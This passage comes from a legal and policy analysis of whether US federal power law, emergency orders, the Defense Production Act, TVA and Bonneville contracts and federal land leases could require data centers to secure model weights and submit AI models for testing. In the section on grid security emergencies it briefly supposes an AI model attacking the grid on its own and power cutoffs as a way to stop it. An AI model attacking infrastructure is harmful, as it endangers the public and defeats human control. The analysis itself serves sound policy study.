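On September 11 the D.C. Circuit ruled against the department in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Judge Pillard's opinion requires the department to identify "a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply" (quoted in the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*). The risk must also call for immediate action by the department in particular, not by the states. The department had described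 only a possible shortfall, without details of its likely size, time or place. Pillard wrote that the department's reading of the statute "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (quoted in Howland (2026), *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

In October, the department asked for a rehearing, arguing that the panel had wrongly required it to defer to the states. West Virginia and twelve other states supported the request. They said the panel had limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. Howland (2026) reported on December 8 in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* that the court had denied the request. The department can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

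Under this ruling, an AI model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon could not justify an order under section 202(c), because the harm would not come from a lack of electricity. A power shortage caused by data centers could justify one, but only if the department showed why it had to act immediately rather than leave the problem to the states.

### Attacks on the grid and critical defense facilities

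Congress added section 215A in 2015 to deal with grid security emergencies, which are cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, solar storms or physical attacks that seriously affect critical parts of the grid, or the imminent danger of one. The president must identify the emergency in writing, and the Secretary can then issue orders without a hearing. The department's rule on these orders, in the Federal Register (2018), describes the power as a supplement to section 202(c). No president appears to have declared such an emergency.

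This power suits the second sample condition, site security, better than section 202(c) does. If an intruder began switching the servers at several Virginia campuses off and on together, the Secretary could order the operators to isolate the power management software and run the sites from simpler controls. As with NERC's standards, a court would have to decide whether a data center is a "user" of the grid facilities at risk. The Secretary could also order Dominion to disconnect the sites.

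The statute requires a "malicious act" for a cyber emergency, so it is somewhat unclear whether an attack on the grid by an AI model, without a human attacker, would qualify. A court would probably not want to resolve that question during the attack. If the model threatened something other than the grid, section 215A would not apply, even if cutting the model's power were the quickest way to stop it.

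The Secretary must also designate facilities that are critical to the country's defense and vulnerable to losing outside power. Grid equipment that serves such a facility becomes "defense critical electric infrastructure", which emergency orders can protect. In his May 23, 2025 executive order *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security*, President Trump directed the Secretary to begin designating AI data centers, where appropriate, if they were located at Energy Department facilities or operated in coordination with them. The department does not appear to have announced any designation of this kind by December 2026, but it might keep one confidential because section 215A protects sensitive information about critical infrastructure.

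Designation would protect a data center more than it would impose duties on it. The definition of defense critical infrastructure excludes equipment that the facility's owner or operator controls, so it would cover Dominion's substation but not the campus's batteries or servers. The campus would have to pay the extra cost of Dominion's emergency measures to protect the campus's power supply. It would not have to secure its model weights or submit its models for testing.

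Congress has considered a more permanent power. In 2010 the House passed the GRID Act, which would have let FERC order lasting measures against weaknesses in the grid's security, but the Senate did not pass it. In December 2020 the Energy Department issued a standing rule that barred certain utilities serving critical defense facilities from buying some Chinese grid equipment. The department relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which deals with foreign threats. The Biden administration suspended the rule the next month and later revoked it.

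### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, as the United States mobilized for the Korean War. Its definition of national defense includes energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure, so the president can use the act without a war or a declared emergency.

Section 101 lets the president require a company to accept certain orders and fill them before others. If the Virginia campus did defense work and faced a three-year wait for transformers, a priority rating could move its order up the manufacturer's list. The government could offer such ratings only to developers that agreed by contract to secure their model weights and allow outside testing. That would create a standing condition, but only for developers that wanted the help. The government would also have to show that each rated order served national defense.

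The same section lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary to promote national defense. A broad reading of those words might let him allocate electricity only to AI companies that met safety conditions, but other parts of the Act make that difficult. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that he cannot otherwise meet defense needs without serious disruption. Section 106 designates energy as a strategic and critical material, but this designation gives the president no new authority over the mandatory allocation or pricing of electricity.

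Presidents have used the Act in energy shortages, but briefly. In January 2001, during California's electricity crisis, President Clinton used it to make gas suppliers keep selling to the utility PG&E, which was close to bankruptcy. President Bush extended the order for about two weeks. At the same time, the Energy Secretary was using section 202(c) to make power companies sell to California.

The power to demand information under section 705 could support a more lasting requirement. In an October 2023 order, President Biden used the Act to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on their training, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. Companies also had to report any very large computing clusters they had. The Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025,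 before the department had finished the rule.

Those reports covered two of the three sample conditions without involving electricity. But they required only disclosure, not a particular level of security or outside testing. The government could argue that it needs the information to judge what American industry can contribute to national defense. An order to fix the problems a report revealed would go beyond a power to collect information. If a company willfully refuses to report, it can be fined up to $10,000 or those responsible can be imprisoned for up to a year, but section 705 does not provide for cutting off its electricity.

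The Trump administration has used the Act mainly to increase supply. In May 2025 the president ordered the Energy Department to use it to set up voluntary agreements that let nuclear companies cooperate on fuel with some protection from antitrust law. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against the AI developer Anthropic unless it dropped limits on military use of its models. He declared the company a supply-chain risk instead. The threat shows that a future government could try to use the Act to remove an AI company's safeguards.

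Most of the Act's powers, including those in sections 101 and 705, were due to expire on September 30, 2025. Congress later extended them to September 30, 2026. An order issued after that date would depend on another extension, and a safety program built on these powers would need Congress to renew them each time they ran out.

### Can a series of temporary orders become a policy?

A defender of broad emergency powers could apply the department's argument about power plants to AI. If the government must wait until a dangerous model is about to cause harm, it may be too late to build the security or do the testing that would have prevented it. Congress wrote these laws in general terms because it could not predict every emergency, and a new law may take years to pass. The president could order a safety measure for 90 days and renew it until Congress acted.

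One objection to using emergency powers for measures the government expects to need indefinitely is that they let the executive avoid the hearings, votes and evidence that normally precede a lasting policy. Klass and Owen similarly argue in *The President and the Power Grid* (2026) that the administration is using powers meant for wartime and sudden emergencies to make lasting policy for the grid. The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026) adds that sudden federal orders discourage investment and disrupt the planning that keeps the grid reliable. AI developers would also find it hard to invest and plan under safety rules that might change every 90 days.

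Repeated renewal can be reasonable when the emergency has a foreseeable end. The department kept two coal units at Virginia's Yorktown plant available from June 2017 to March 2019, while Dominion finished a transmission line that would replace them. By contrast, the Campbell plant's replacements had already won approval when the department intervened. A 90-day order to protect power controls while a data center repaired a known software flaw would resemble the Yorktown orders. An order to test every new frontier model would have no foreseeable end, because developers keep training new ones.

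President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025. In practice, Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end a declared national emergency, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump’s Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). But such a declaration does not expand the Secretary's authority under section 202(c). The Secretary must still find an electricity emergency of the kind that section covers. Courts also examine which actions an emergency law allows. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a president's emergency power to regulate imports did not include tariffs.

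A developer that received an unlawful order under section 202(c) could ask the department for rehearing and then go to the D.C. Circuit, where the Michigan ruling would bind the panel. The developer might still have to obey the order while it waited. The court struck down the first Campbell order almost 16 months after the department issued it and more than a year after it expired.

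## What can Washington require where it sells the power or owns the site?

The federal government sells electricity in parts of the country, and since 2025 it has offered some of its own land for AI data centers. As a seller or landlord, it can bargain for terms that it could not impose as a regulator. A power contract or lease can also last for decades, unlike an emergency order, which expires. But a company that dislikes the terms can usually build somewhere else.

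### The federal power sellers

Five federal bodies sell electricity. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government corporation that Congress set up in 1933, runs its own power plants and supplies about 10 million people in Tennessee and parts of six neighboring states. The other four, the power marketing administrations, belong to the Energy Department and mostly sell power from federal dams. The largest seller, the Bonneville Power Administration, sells the power from 31 federal hydroelectric projects and one nuclear plant in the Northwest. The Western, Southwestern and Southeastern administrations cover other regions. TVA generates roughly 4% of the country's electricity, and the four administrations sell roughly another 3%.

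TVA and the federal power marketing administrations sell nearly all of their power wholesale. TVA supplies about 150 local power companies and has only a few dozen direct customers, mostly large industrial plants and federal sites. The power marketing administrations must give preference to public bodies and cooperatives. A data center in these regions therefore usually buys from a city utility or a cooperative, much as the Virginia campus buys from Dominion.

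TVA can impose a condition on a data center through the local utility more easily than FERC can, because TVA controls that utility's retail rates through its wholesale contracts. FERC does not set TVA's rates, and state commissions generally do not regulate the local utilities that buy from it. TVA therefore holds much of the authority that FERC and a state commission divide between them elsewhere.

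The White House also has more control over these sellers than it traditionally had over FERC. The president appoints TVA's nine directors and fired three of them in 2025. Bonneville's administrator answers to the Energy Secretary.

### How TVA handled xAI's request in Memphis

In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked the city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), for 150 MW for its Colossus data center in Memphis. MLGW signed the contract with xAI and is the largest customer of the federal Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), according to WKMS (2024). The Memphis Flyer reported that TVA's board must approve any load above 100 MW, so the request also needed federal approval.

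Environmental groups wanted TVA to refuse xAI's request for power. MLGW (2024) told TVA in a letter that several of the groups' concerns were outside MLGW's purview because it only provides utilities. But it urged TVA's board to approve the power only if xAI agreed by contract to reduce stress on the grid, especially at peak times and in extreme weather.

Jeff Lyash, then TVA's chief executive, said that TVA was obligated to serve its power companies and could not deny the request, according to LPM's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024). "Our answer will always be yes," he said, but he added that TVA could decide when and under what conditions. xAI agreed to install large batteries and to show that it could cut its demand within 30 minutes of a request from TVA. The board approved the 150 MW on November 7, 2024. E&E News' *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power 'world's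 largest supercomputer'* called the approval the last major regulatory hurdle for that amount of power. In February 2026 the board authorized up to 150 MW more, according to WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*.

TVA used a contract to get roughly what PJM had sought through a tariff in its rejected curtailment plan. TVA did not have to show FERC that it was staying out of retail service, and it did not need Tennessee's commission to approve the arrangement.

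MLGW set its own conditions, which the Memphis Flyer lists as energy storage, recycled water and "positive community impact". TVA officials said that xAI had met or exceeded them. Recycled water has little to do with electricity, but MLGW also runs the city's water system, and using recycled water would reduce demand on the aquifer that supplies it. Community impact is a looser requirement. A supplier can apparently get a customer to agree to more than its core business requires if the customer badly needs what it sells and would rather agree than sue. While xAI waited, gas turbines at the site supplied part of the load.

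### Would TVA's statute allow an AI safety condition?

Section 10 of the TVA Act lets the board include terms in its power contracts that it judges "necessary or desirable for carrying out the purposes" of the Act. Those purposes are broader than the Federal Power Act's and include navigation, flood control, the region's agricultural and industrial development, and national defense.

TVA could easily justify requiring data centers to ride through voltage dips, since it has to keep its own system stable. It would have a stronger case than FERC for requiring them to protect model weights, because it could point to national defense. However, the Act mentions defense in connection with federal properties at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, where the government had built munitions plants and begun a dam during the First World War. A court might decide that Congress meant to keep those properties available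 for war, not to give TVA a general defense mission.

A requirement for outside testing of frontier models would be the hardest to defend. TVA could argue that a dangerous AI system would harm the region's development, but so would many things that nobody expects a power company to regulate. Under *NAACP*, a court would read the statute's general words in light of its main purposes. Under *West Virginia*, it might also ask why Congress would have left such an important question to a regional utility.

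Unlike FERC, TVA can answer a legal challenge by arguing that it is selling its own property. In *Ashwander v. TVA* (1936), the Supreme Court upheld TVA's sale of power from the dam at Muscle Shoals partly because the Constitution lets Congress dispose of federal property. Courts have also given TVA considerable discretion in running its business. In *Holbrook v. TVA* (2022), the federal appeals court in Richmond declined to review TVA's rates because Congress had left them to the board's discretion. A safety condition is not a rate, so the case does not settle whether courts would review one, but it suggests that they would be less willing to interfere with TVA's contracts than with a FERC tariff.

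The obligation that Lyash described is a more practical limit. TVA's contracts with the local companies commit it to supplying their needs. To refuse power to a data center over model testing, TVA would have to find a basis for a testing condition in those contracts or renegotiate them, and then get the local company to put the condition in the data center's contract. It could act faster with a new data center that wanted to buy from TVA directly. By law, TVA can sell only in and around the area it served in 1957, so none of this would affect the campus in Virginia unless it were in the small part of the state that TVA supplies.

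### Why Bonneville has less influence

Bonneville's rule for "new large single loads" comes from the Northwest Power Act of 1980 and applies when one facility's demand grows by 10 average megawatts or more within 12 months. An average megawatt is one megawatt used continuously for a year, or 8,760 megawatt-hours, so the threshold is 87,600 megawatt-hours of growth. A 500 MW campus running at full load for a year would use 50 times that amount.

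Under the rule, a utility can't serve such a load with Bonneville's cheapest power, which comes mostly from the dams. It must pay Bonneville a separate rate, meant to reflect the cost of new supply, or find the power elsewhere. Congress wanted to stop a few big industrial customers from using up cheap hydropower that households already relied on. Bonneville Power Administration's *New Large Single Load* explains that Bonneville applies the rule through its power sales contracts, which require a utility to give reasonable notice of a load that may qualify. Bonneville then assesses how fast the facility could grow. Loads that a utility had committed to serve before September 1, 1979, are exempt until they grow by more than the threshold in a later 12-month period.

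This is a useful precedent for treating large sites differently, but a poor one for AI safety, because the rule depends on how much a facility's demand grows, regardless of the customer's business. The rule also weakens Bonneville's bargaining position. A data center can't get the cheap power, so its utility has less reason to buy from Bonneville, and a utility that buys elsewhere avoids any condition in Bonneville's power contract.

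The 1980 Act also requires Bonneville to offer firm power to eligible utilities that ask for it, and forbids direct sales to new industrial customers. An older statute lets the administrator make contracts on the terms he considers necessary, but the laws behind the four administrations describe their purpose as spreading the use of federal power widely, at the lowest rates consistent with sound business principles. Congress has used legislation to require more of the administrations' customers. In 1992, for example, it required Western's customers to prepare long-term resource plans. An administrator would have no comparable authority to require outside testing of AI models.

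The timing is also bad for new terms, because Bonneville and its utility customers signed their next long-term contracts in 2025, and these run from October 2028 until 2044. Bonneville could instead try to set conditions on access to its transmission lines, which make up about three-quarters of the Northwest's high-voltage grid. But Congress has told it to offer spare capacity on those lines to all utilities on a fair and nondiscriminatory basis, so a condition unrelated to electricity would meet much the same objection as it would in a FERC tariff.

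### Two executive orders on federal land

The federal government came closest to connecting data centers with AI safety in its role as a landlord. On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It directed the Defense and Energy Departments each to find, if possible, at least three sites that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centers.

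Bidders would have had to describe the frontier training they planned and the security measures they proposed, and the departments would have considered security in choosing among them. The leases would then have required the winners to:

- follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which expressly covered model weights;
- sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on joint research and evaluations of the models' risks;
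- report who was financing the data center and the models, and exclude investors whom the government considered a security risk;
- buy enough new clean power to match the site's use hour by hour.

The security and evaluation terms correspond to two of the three sample conditions. The evaluation term was weaker than a testing requirement because it called for collaboration and set no standard that a model had to pass before the developer could train or release it. But it covered any model developed, modified, run or even just stored at the site, so a developer could not have avoided it by training the model elsewhere and running it on federal land. Both terms applied only as far as the departments' legal authority allowed.

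On July 23, 2025, before the Energy Department had asked for any bids, President Trump revoked the order and replaced it with executive order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order covers data centers with more than 100 MW of new AI load, speeds up their permits and tells the Interior and Energy Departments to offer them suitable land. The Defense Department is to lease land on military bases, "subject to security and force protection considerations". The new order does not require anyone to protect model weights or evaluate models.

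It doesn't forbid such requirements either, and the leasing statutes it cites leave room for them. One, a section of the 1977 law that created the Energy Department, lets the Secretary lease certain unneeded property on terms he considers appropriate "to promote national security or the public interest". The law on leasing military land has similar wording. After *NAACP*, the words "public interest" might not be enough to support an AI safety term. But these statutes name national security or national defense separately, and they concern the government's own property. A lease that required a tenant to guard its model weights, or to test for abilities useful to a foreign military or a terrorist, would have a much better legal basis than a transmission tariff with the same requirements.

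The 1977 law covers only property at sites that the department is closing or reconfiguring. It limits a lease to 10 years unless the Secretary finds that a longer renewal option would serve national security or the public interest. An AI developer would probably want that option, which would give the Secretary another chance to ask for something in return.

### What the Energy Department has asked for

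The Department of Energy identified 16 possible sites in April 2025 and in July chose four to offer first, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. It first requested applications in September, for Idaho National Laboratory, according to its *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). Projects there had to be viable without direct government funding, and applicants could discuss supplying power or computing to the government, according to Mondaq's *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*.

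A site in Ohio that was not among the four has since become the largest project.

| Site | Planned data center | Planned power supply | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 GW, partly on private land | 10 GW of new generation connected to the grid, mostly gas | Developer chosen; agreement with the county still not final |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of new gas plants connected to the grid, plus batteries | Developer chosen; power contract needs state approval |
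| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW | About 2 GW on site, first gas and then nuclear | Developer chosen to negotiate a lease |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None for now | None for now | Department turned down the proposals |

The Department of Energy's published terms are about electricity and money. At Portsmouth, SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank, will build the generation, pay for $4.2 billion of transmission with the utility AEP Ohio and offer its surplus power to the grid, according to *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). The Paducah announcement contains similar promises. Neither announcement mentions testing AI models or protecting their weights. For Savannah River, the department's nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, said that any lease would depend on "safety and security evaluations", but did not say whether these would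 cover AI models (NNSA, 2026).

There may still be time to add terms. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that in August the department was concentrating on completing and signing the Portsmouth and Paducah leases. But the developers have already announced their partners and investments, so the government would have less bargaining power than it had under Biden's plan, which gave bidders the security terms at the start.

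Portsmouth also shows how easily a project can spread beyond land the government controls. SB Energy said it would divide the 10 GW between the federal site and private land nearby, but had not settled how much would go where (Forster, 2026, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*). Its application for a state environmental permit described a 10 GW complex on about 1,016 acres of private land. In August OpenAI announced that it would lease about 8 GW of the campus for 20 years, but it was unclear whether its first buildings would stand on federal land (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). On November 18 the county commissioners approved a non-binding term sheet (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*), which describes up to 17 buildings "at and around" the site (Pike County, 2026).

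If a safety term applied only to federal land, OpenAI could train its most capable models in a building on the farmland next door. The government could prevent this by requiring SB Energy, as a condition of the federal lease, to accept the term for the whole campus and pass it on to its tenants. SB Energy might accept if it needed the federal parcels badly enough, but it needs them less if it can build more of the campus on private land.

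### Where state law still applies

A federal lease can bind a tenant without involving a utility, but the tenant still needs electricity. At Paducah, the cooperative Jackson Purchase Energy will provide retail service using wholesale power from another cooperative, Big Rivers. Their agreement needs approval from Kentucky's utility commission, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The commission recently reviewed a contract between Big Rivers and another data center, at a former aluminum smelter. It considered whether the rates were fair, who bore the financial risk and how other customers were protected, News From The States reported. Kentucky could therefore delay a data center on federal land over its electricity costs, even if Washington was satisfied with its safety plans.

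Portsmouth also depends on the local grid. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW to be ready in 2028 and to come mainly from existing supply. With its on-site plants, Savannah River might not need a utility for most of its power, but state law on who may sell electricity could still matter if one company owned the plant and another owned the servers.

The federal government can't avoid state electricity law by buying the power itself and passing it to the tenant. Section 591 of title 40 of the U.S. Code, *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, bars federal agencies from using federal funds to buy electricity in a way that conflicts with state law on electric service, including state commission rulings and the territories that states assign to utilities. It makes exceptions for certain energy-saving contracts and for military bases, which may use another supplier if the local utility is unwilling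 or unable to meet unusual reliability standards that national defense requires. That last exception could help a military data center that needed an exceptionally steady supply, but it is unrelated to what the AI models can do.

Congress passed the original version of section 591 in 1987, after a dispute about Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota. The Air Force wanted to choose its electricity supplier by competitive bidding, but the state had divided the base between two utilities. A federal appeals court sided with the Air Force that year because the base was under exclusive federal jurisdiction, meaning that Congress, not the state, made the law there. When the case returned in 1990, the same court held that Congress had not clearly given up that jurisdiction in the new statute, so South Dakota still could not choose the supplier.

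State law can apply differently from one federal site to another. The federal government has exclusive jurisdiction over land it owns only if the state consented to the purchase or ceded its authority. Since 1940, the responsible agency has also had to accept jurisdiction formally. Many older military bases meet these tests. On much other federal land, the government is only an owner, and state law applies to private tenants unless it conflicts with federal law. One site can contain both kinds of land if the government acquired its parcels at different times.

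Even where federal jurisdiction over a site is exclusive, the utility's plants and lines are usually outside the site and under state regulation. Exclusive jurisdiction removes competing state rules but gives the Energy Secretary no new powers, so a safety condition would still have to come from a lease or an act of Congress.

### How much capacity could these routes cover?

The three active Energy Department projects total 12.8 GW. If half of the Portsmouth campus were on private land outside the lease terms, the total would fall to 7.8 GW. TVA's potential share is harder to estimate because the 300 MW its board has approved for xAI is only part of its data center demand. A rough approach is to assume that TVA's share of the country's data centers matches its 4% share of electricity generation.

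Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected in 2024 that American data centers would need between 74 and 132 GW by 2028. Four percent of that is about 3 to 5 GW. Adding the federal sites brings this to roughly 11 to 18 GW, or between a tenth and a fifth of the projected total. The estimate leaves out Bonneville and the other power marketing administrations, whose contracts give them little control over new data centers. It also leaves out military bases, although the Air Force offered land at five of them in October 2025.

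These shares are probably too high, because construction is scheduled to run to 2032 at Portsmouth and 2031 at Paducah, and national demand will probably keep growing after 2028. In 2028, Portsmouth is expected to have only 800 MW ready, about 1% of even the lower projection. The share could be larger for frontier AI, since only a few companies train the most capable models and OpenAI alone plans to lease 8 GW at Portsmouth. That would help a government mainly concerned about OpenAI, but OpenAI's competitors could keep building on private land with power from utilities that Washington does not own.

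## Which data centers would a federal electricity condition miss?

Suppose FERC could lawfully write a safety condition into transmission service, so that the 500 MW campus in Virginia got power through PJM only if Dominion made sure the campus complied. The condition would miss an identical campus in Abilene, Texas, which would use power lines that FERC doesn't regulate. It could also miss one in Georgia if the campus bought power from a utility that uses its own lines and so purchases no transmission service. A campus with its own gas plant could also fall outside the condition, because it might not need the grid at all.

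### The separate Texas grid

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves about 90% of the state's demand. The grid connects to its neighbors only through a few converter stations that pass limited amounts of power, so it is largely cut off from the interstate power that gives FERC its authority elsewhere. In its June order to PJM, FERC used sales within ERCOT as its example of wholesale sales that Congress left to the states.

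After 1935, Texas utilities deliberately kept their grid separate from those of other states. In May 1976 one of them, whose parent company also owned utilities in Oklahoma, sent power into Oklahoma for a few hours to bring the Texas grid under federal jurisdiction. Other Texas utilities quickly cut their links to it, and years of litigation followed. Congress then let the federal regulator order connections between Texas and other states without gaining general authority over the companies that complied. The Texas grid's main links to the rest of the country rely on such orders.

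ERCOT's territory has some of the largest AI projects in the country. Amazon's planned gas plant in Pecos County would be larger than any now operating in the United States, according to CTV News' *Amazon behind massive private gas plant for new data centres*. E&E News' *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant* reports that Microsoft has agreed to buy power for 20 years from a plant Chevron is building in the next county. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a report from the market research company Cleanview, includes two more campuses, both for OpenAI.

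| Campus | AI company | Planned power supply on site | Planned use of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GW Ranch, Pecos County | Amazon | 7.65 GW | None at first, possibly later |
| Reeves County | Microsoft | 2.67 GW | Off-grid |
| Stargate Frontier, Shackelford County | OpenAI | 2.58 GW | Off-grid |
| Stargate Abilene | OpenAI | About 1.2 GW | Grid service alongside the gas plant |

Some Texas projects are outside ERCOT, such as Meta's data center in El Paso and the campus near Amarillo where Fermi America has proposed up to 17 GW. FERC regulates interstate transmission in both places.

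ERCOT had requests to connect about 226 GW of large loads in November 2025, nearly four times as much as at the end of 2024. Developers often apply in several places and build in one, so most of this demand may never appear in Texas. Two groups that promote grid technology told FERC that PJM could host as much as 70% of future American data centers. If they're right, a condition in PJM's tariff would cover most of them, but it could still miss many of the sites that train the most capable models.

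Federal reliability standards and emergency orders apply in ERCOT, but Texas regulates the ordinary terms of service for data centers there. The state passed a law on large loads in 2025.

### City utilities and cooperatives

Section 201(f) of the Federal Power Act exempts federal, state and local government bodies from most of FERC's authority, unless a provision specifically mentions them. It also exempts cooperatives that have financing under the Rural Electrification Act or sell less than 4 million megawatt-hours a year. Government-owned utilities are therefore mostly not "public utilities" under the Act. Together with cooperatives, they serve more than a quarter of American electricity customers. The largest of these utilities, the federal Tennessee Valley Authority, is exempt.

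The Virginia campus would use about 4.4 million megawatt-hours a year at full load. A small cooperative without federal financing would therefore lose its exemption by serving that customer alone, while a cooperative with a federal loan would keep it no matter how much it sold.

The exemption makes less difference inside a regional grid operator's territory. FERC left the city of Cleveland's utility and East Kentucky Power Cooperative off the list of transmission owners that had to answer its June order. But PJM itself is subject to FERC, and "any electric utility" is an Eligible Customer under PJM's tariff. If Cleveland's utility wanted PJM transmission for a data center, it would have to accept the terms of that service, including the safety condition. FERC can also review an exempt owner's transmission rates when they form part of PJM's tariff.

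The gap is wider where an exempt utility owns the lines and runs its own system. The Salt River Project, a public body that serves much of the Phoenix area, could connect a data center without buying transmission from a company that FERC regulates. Under section 211A of the Act, FERC may require larger exempt utilities to carry other companies' power on terms comparable to those they give themselves. But if a utility imposes no safety condition on its own service, comparable terms don't include one either.

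### Bundled service in the Southeast

The big private utilities in the Southeast, such as Georgia Power and Duke Energy Carolinas, are public utilities under the Act, so section 201(f) doesn't exempt them. But they generate most of their power and deliver it over their own lines as bundled service, without a regional grid operator.

In Virginia, Dominion takes transmission service under PJM's tariff to supply the campus, which gives FERC a transaction to regulate. Georgia Power would supply a similar campus with its own power over its own system, so FERC would have no such transaction to regulate.

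| What happens in Georgia or the Carolinas | Can FERC set the terms? |
|---|---|
| A private utility sells power to a city or cooperative for resale | Yes |
| A private utility carries another supplier's power to a city or cooperative | Yes |
| A power plant connects to a private utility's lines to sell at wholesale | Yes |
| Utilities plan regional transmission | FERC regulates the planning process, but states approve most of the lines |
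| A private utility carries its own power to a data center as part of bundled service | FERC has left these terms to the states; the Supreme Court has not decided whether it must |
| The utility sells power to the data center | No |

A condition in Duke's transmission tariff would therefore apply unevenly. A cooperative that bought transmission from Duke to serve a data center would have to pass the condition on, but the condition would not apply if Duke served the same data center itself. The cooperative could complain of undue discrimination, and data centers would have a reason to choose Duke. FERC could avoid this only by extending the condition to bundled service, which would raise the question the Supreme Court left undecided in 2002.

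FERC's June argument, which relied on the cost of upgrades in federal transmission rates, would also be harder to use in the Southeast, where private utilities recover most of that cost through retail rates that states set. Cities and cooperatives that buy transmission still pay some of it, so FERC could make the argument, but it would have a smaller federal interest to protect.

FERC has relied on persuasion so far. Chairman Laura Swett and Commissioner Rosner encouraged utilities outside the grid operators' regions to propose their own large-load reforms, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. Commissioner LaCerte was blunter about FERC using its authority, saying "we will not hesitate to do so if our hand is forced."

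### How much supply is going off-grid?

Estimates of how much power data centers plan to generate for themselves vary widely because they count different things. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, has tracked 181 GW of proposed gas plants alongside data centers worldwide, including 165 GW in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). Its global figure in March was 114 GW, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). These figures are for announced plans and are not forecasts.

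In mid-2026, Thomas counted about 90 GW at 59 American sites, more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country. Only about 2 GW was operating, and 60% was still at the announcement stage. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the total had passed 100 GW by October. Since the earlier report, operating capacity had nearly doubled and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled, which implies about 4 GW of each.

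Equipment orders are better evidence than announcements because buyers have to put down money. In *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (2026), Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros of the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power at AI data centers. But a binding order can outlast the project it was meant for, and some buyers are already reselling turbines.

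None of these totals measures how much capacity will stay off the grid permanently. Many developers want their own power plant only until the utility can connect them. An Amazon spokesperson said the Pecos County campus was "designed to transition to grid-connected service" (Oladimeji, 2026, *Amazon Acquires 8,000-Acre Texas Site for Gas-Powered Data Center*). If that happens, a federal electricity condition would still miss the campus, because the local grid is ERCOT's.

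In Virginia, the developer Vantage has run a data center on its own gas turbines since September 2025 and plans to connect to the grid eventually, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. A condition in PJM's tariff could apply to the site once it connects. But BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) says that once developers have paid for a "temporary" gas plant, they may find it cheaper to keep running it.

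### Laws that make private grids easier

A company can usually generate electricity for its own use without becoming a utility. But when one company owns the power plant and another owns the servers, many states treat the plant's owner as a utility or give the local utility the exclusive right to serve the site.

Several states have changed their laws to make private power supply easier. In 2025 Utah let customers with very large new loads contract for service from a private power system, West Virginia created a program for data center microgrids, and New Hampshire exempted certain off-grid suppliers from utility regulation. Thomas also describes an Ohio law that gives on-site power plants a 45-day approval process with no public hearing, and a New Mexico law that lets microgrids avoid the state's renewable energy requirements.

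FERC probably has no authority over a private system that stays within one state and never connects to the grid. The system's electricity doesn't enter interstate commerce, and its wires aren't part of an interconnected transmission network, so NERC's standards wouldn't apply either. FERC may have authority over a private line that crosses a state border. xAI's Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, but its power plant is just over the border in Southaven, Mississippi, so moving the power to Memphis looks like interstate transmission. xAI could cite the Act's exclusion for facilities that carry power "consumed wholly by the transmitter", but an affiliate bought the plant's site, so the transmitter and the consumer may be different companies.

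The *DATA Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January, would remove most of this uncertainty. It would create a category called a "consumer-regulated electric utility", which would have to be new, serve only new loads and have no connection to the grid, even for backup. Such a utility would be exempt from the Federal Power Act, including reliability standards, and from federal regulation on matters under FERC or the Energy Secretary. The exemption would probably also block emergency orders to the utility. The utility would lose the exemption immediately if it connected to the grid.

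The bill doesn't expressly override state laws on who may sell electricity, so a developer might still need its state's permission. Representative Nick Begich introduced a House version, *To amend the Federal Power Act to exempt consumer-regulated electric utilities* (2026), in April. In mid-2026, PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *S. 3585 (119th)*, still listed the Senate version as in committee and recorded no activity there.

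### Who still has a say over an off-grid site

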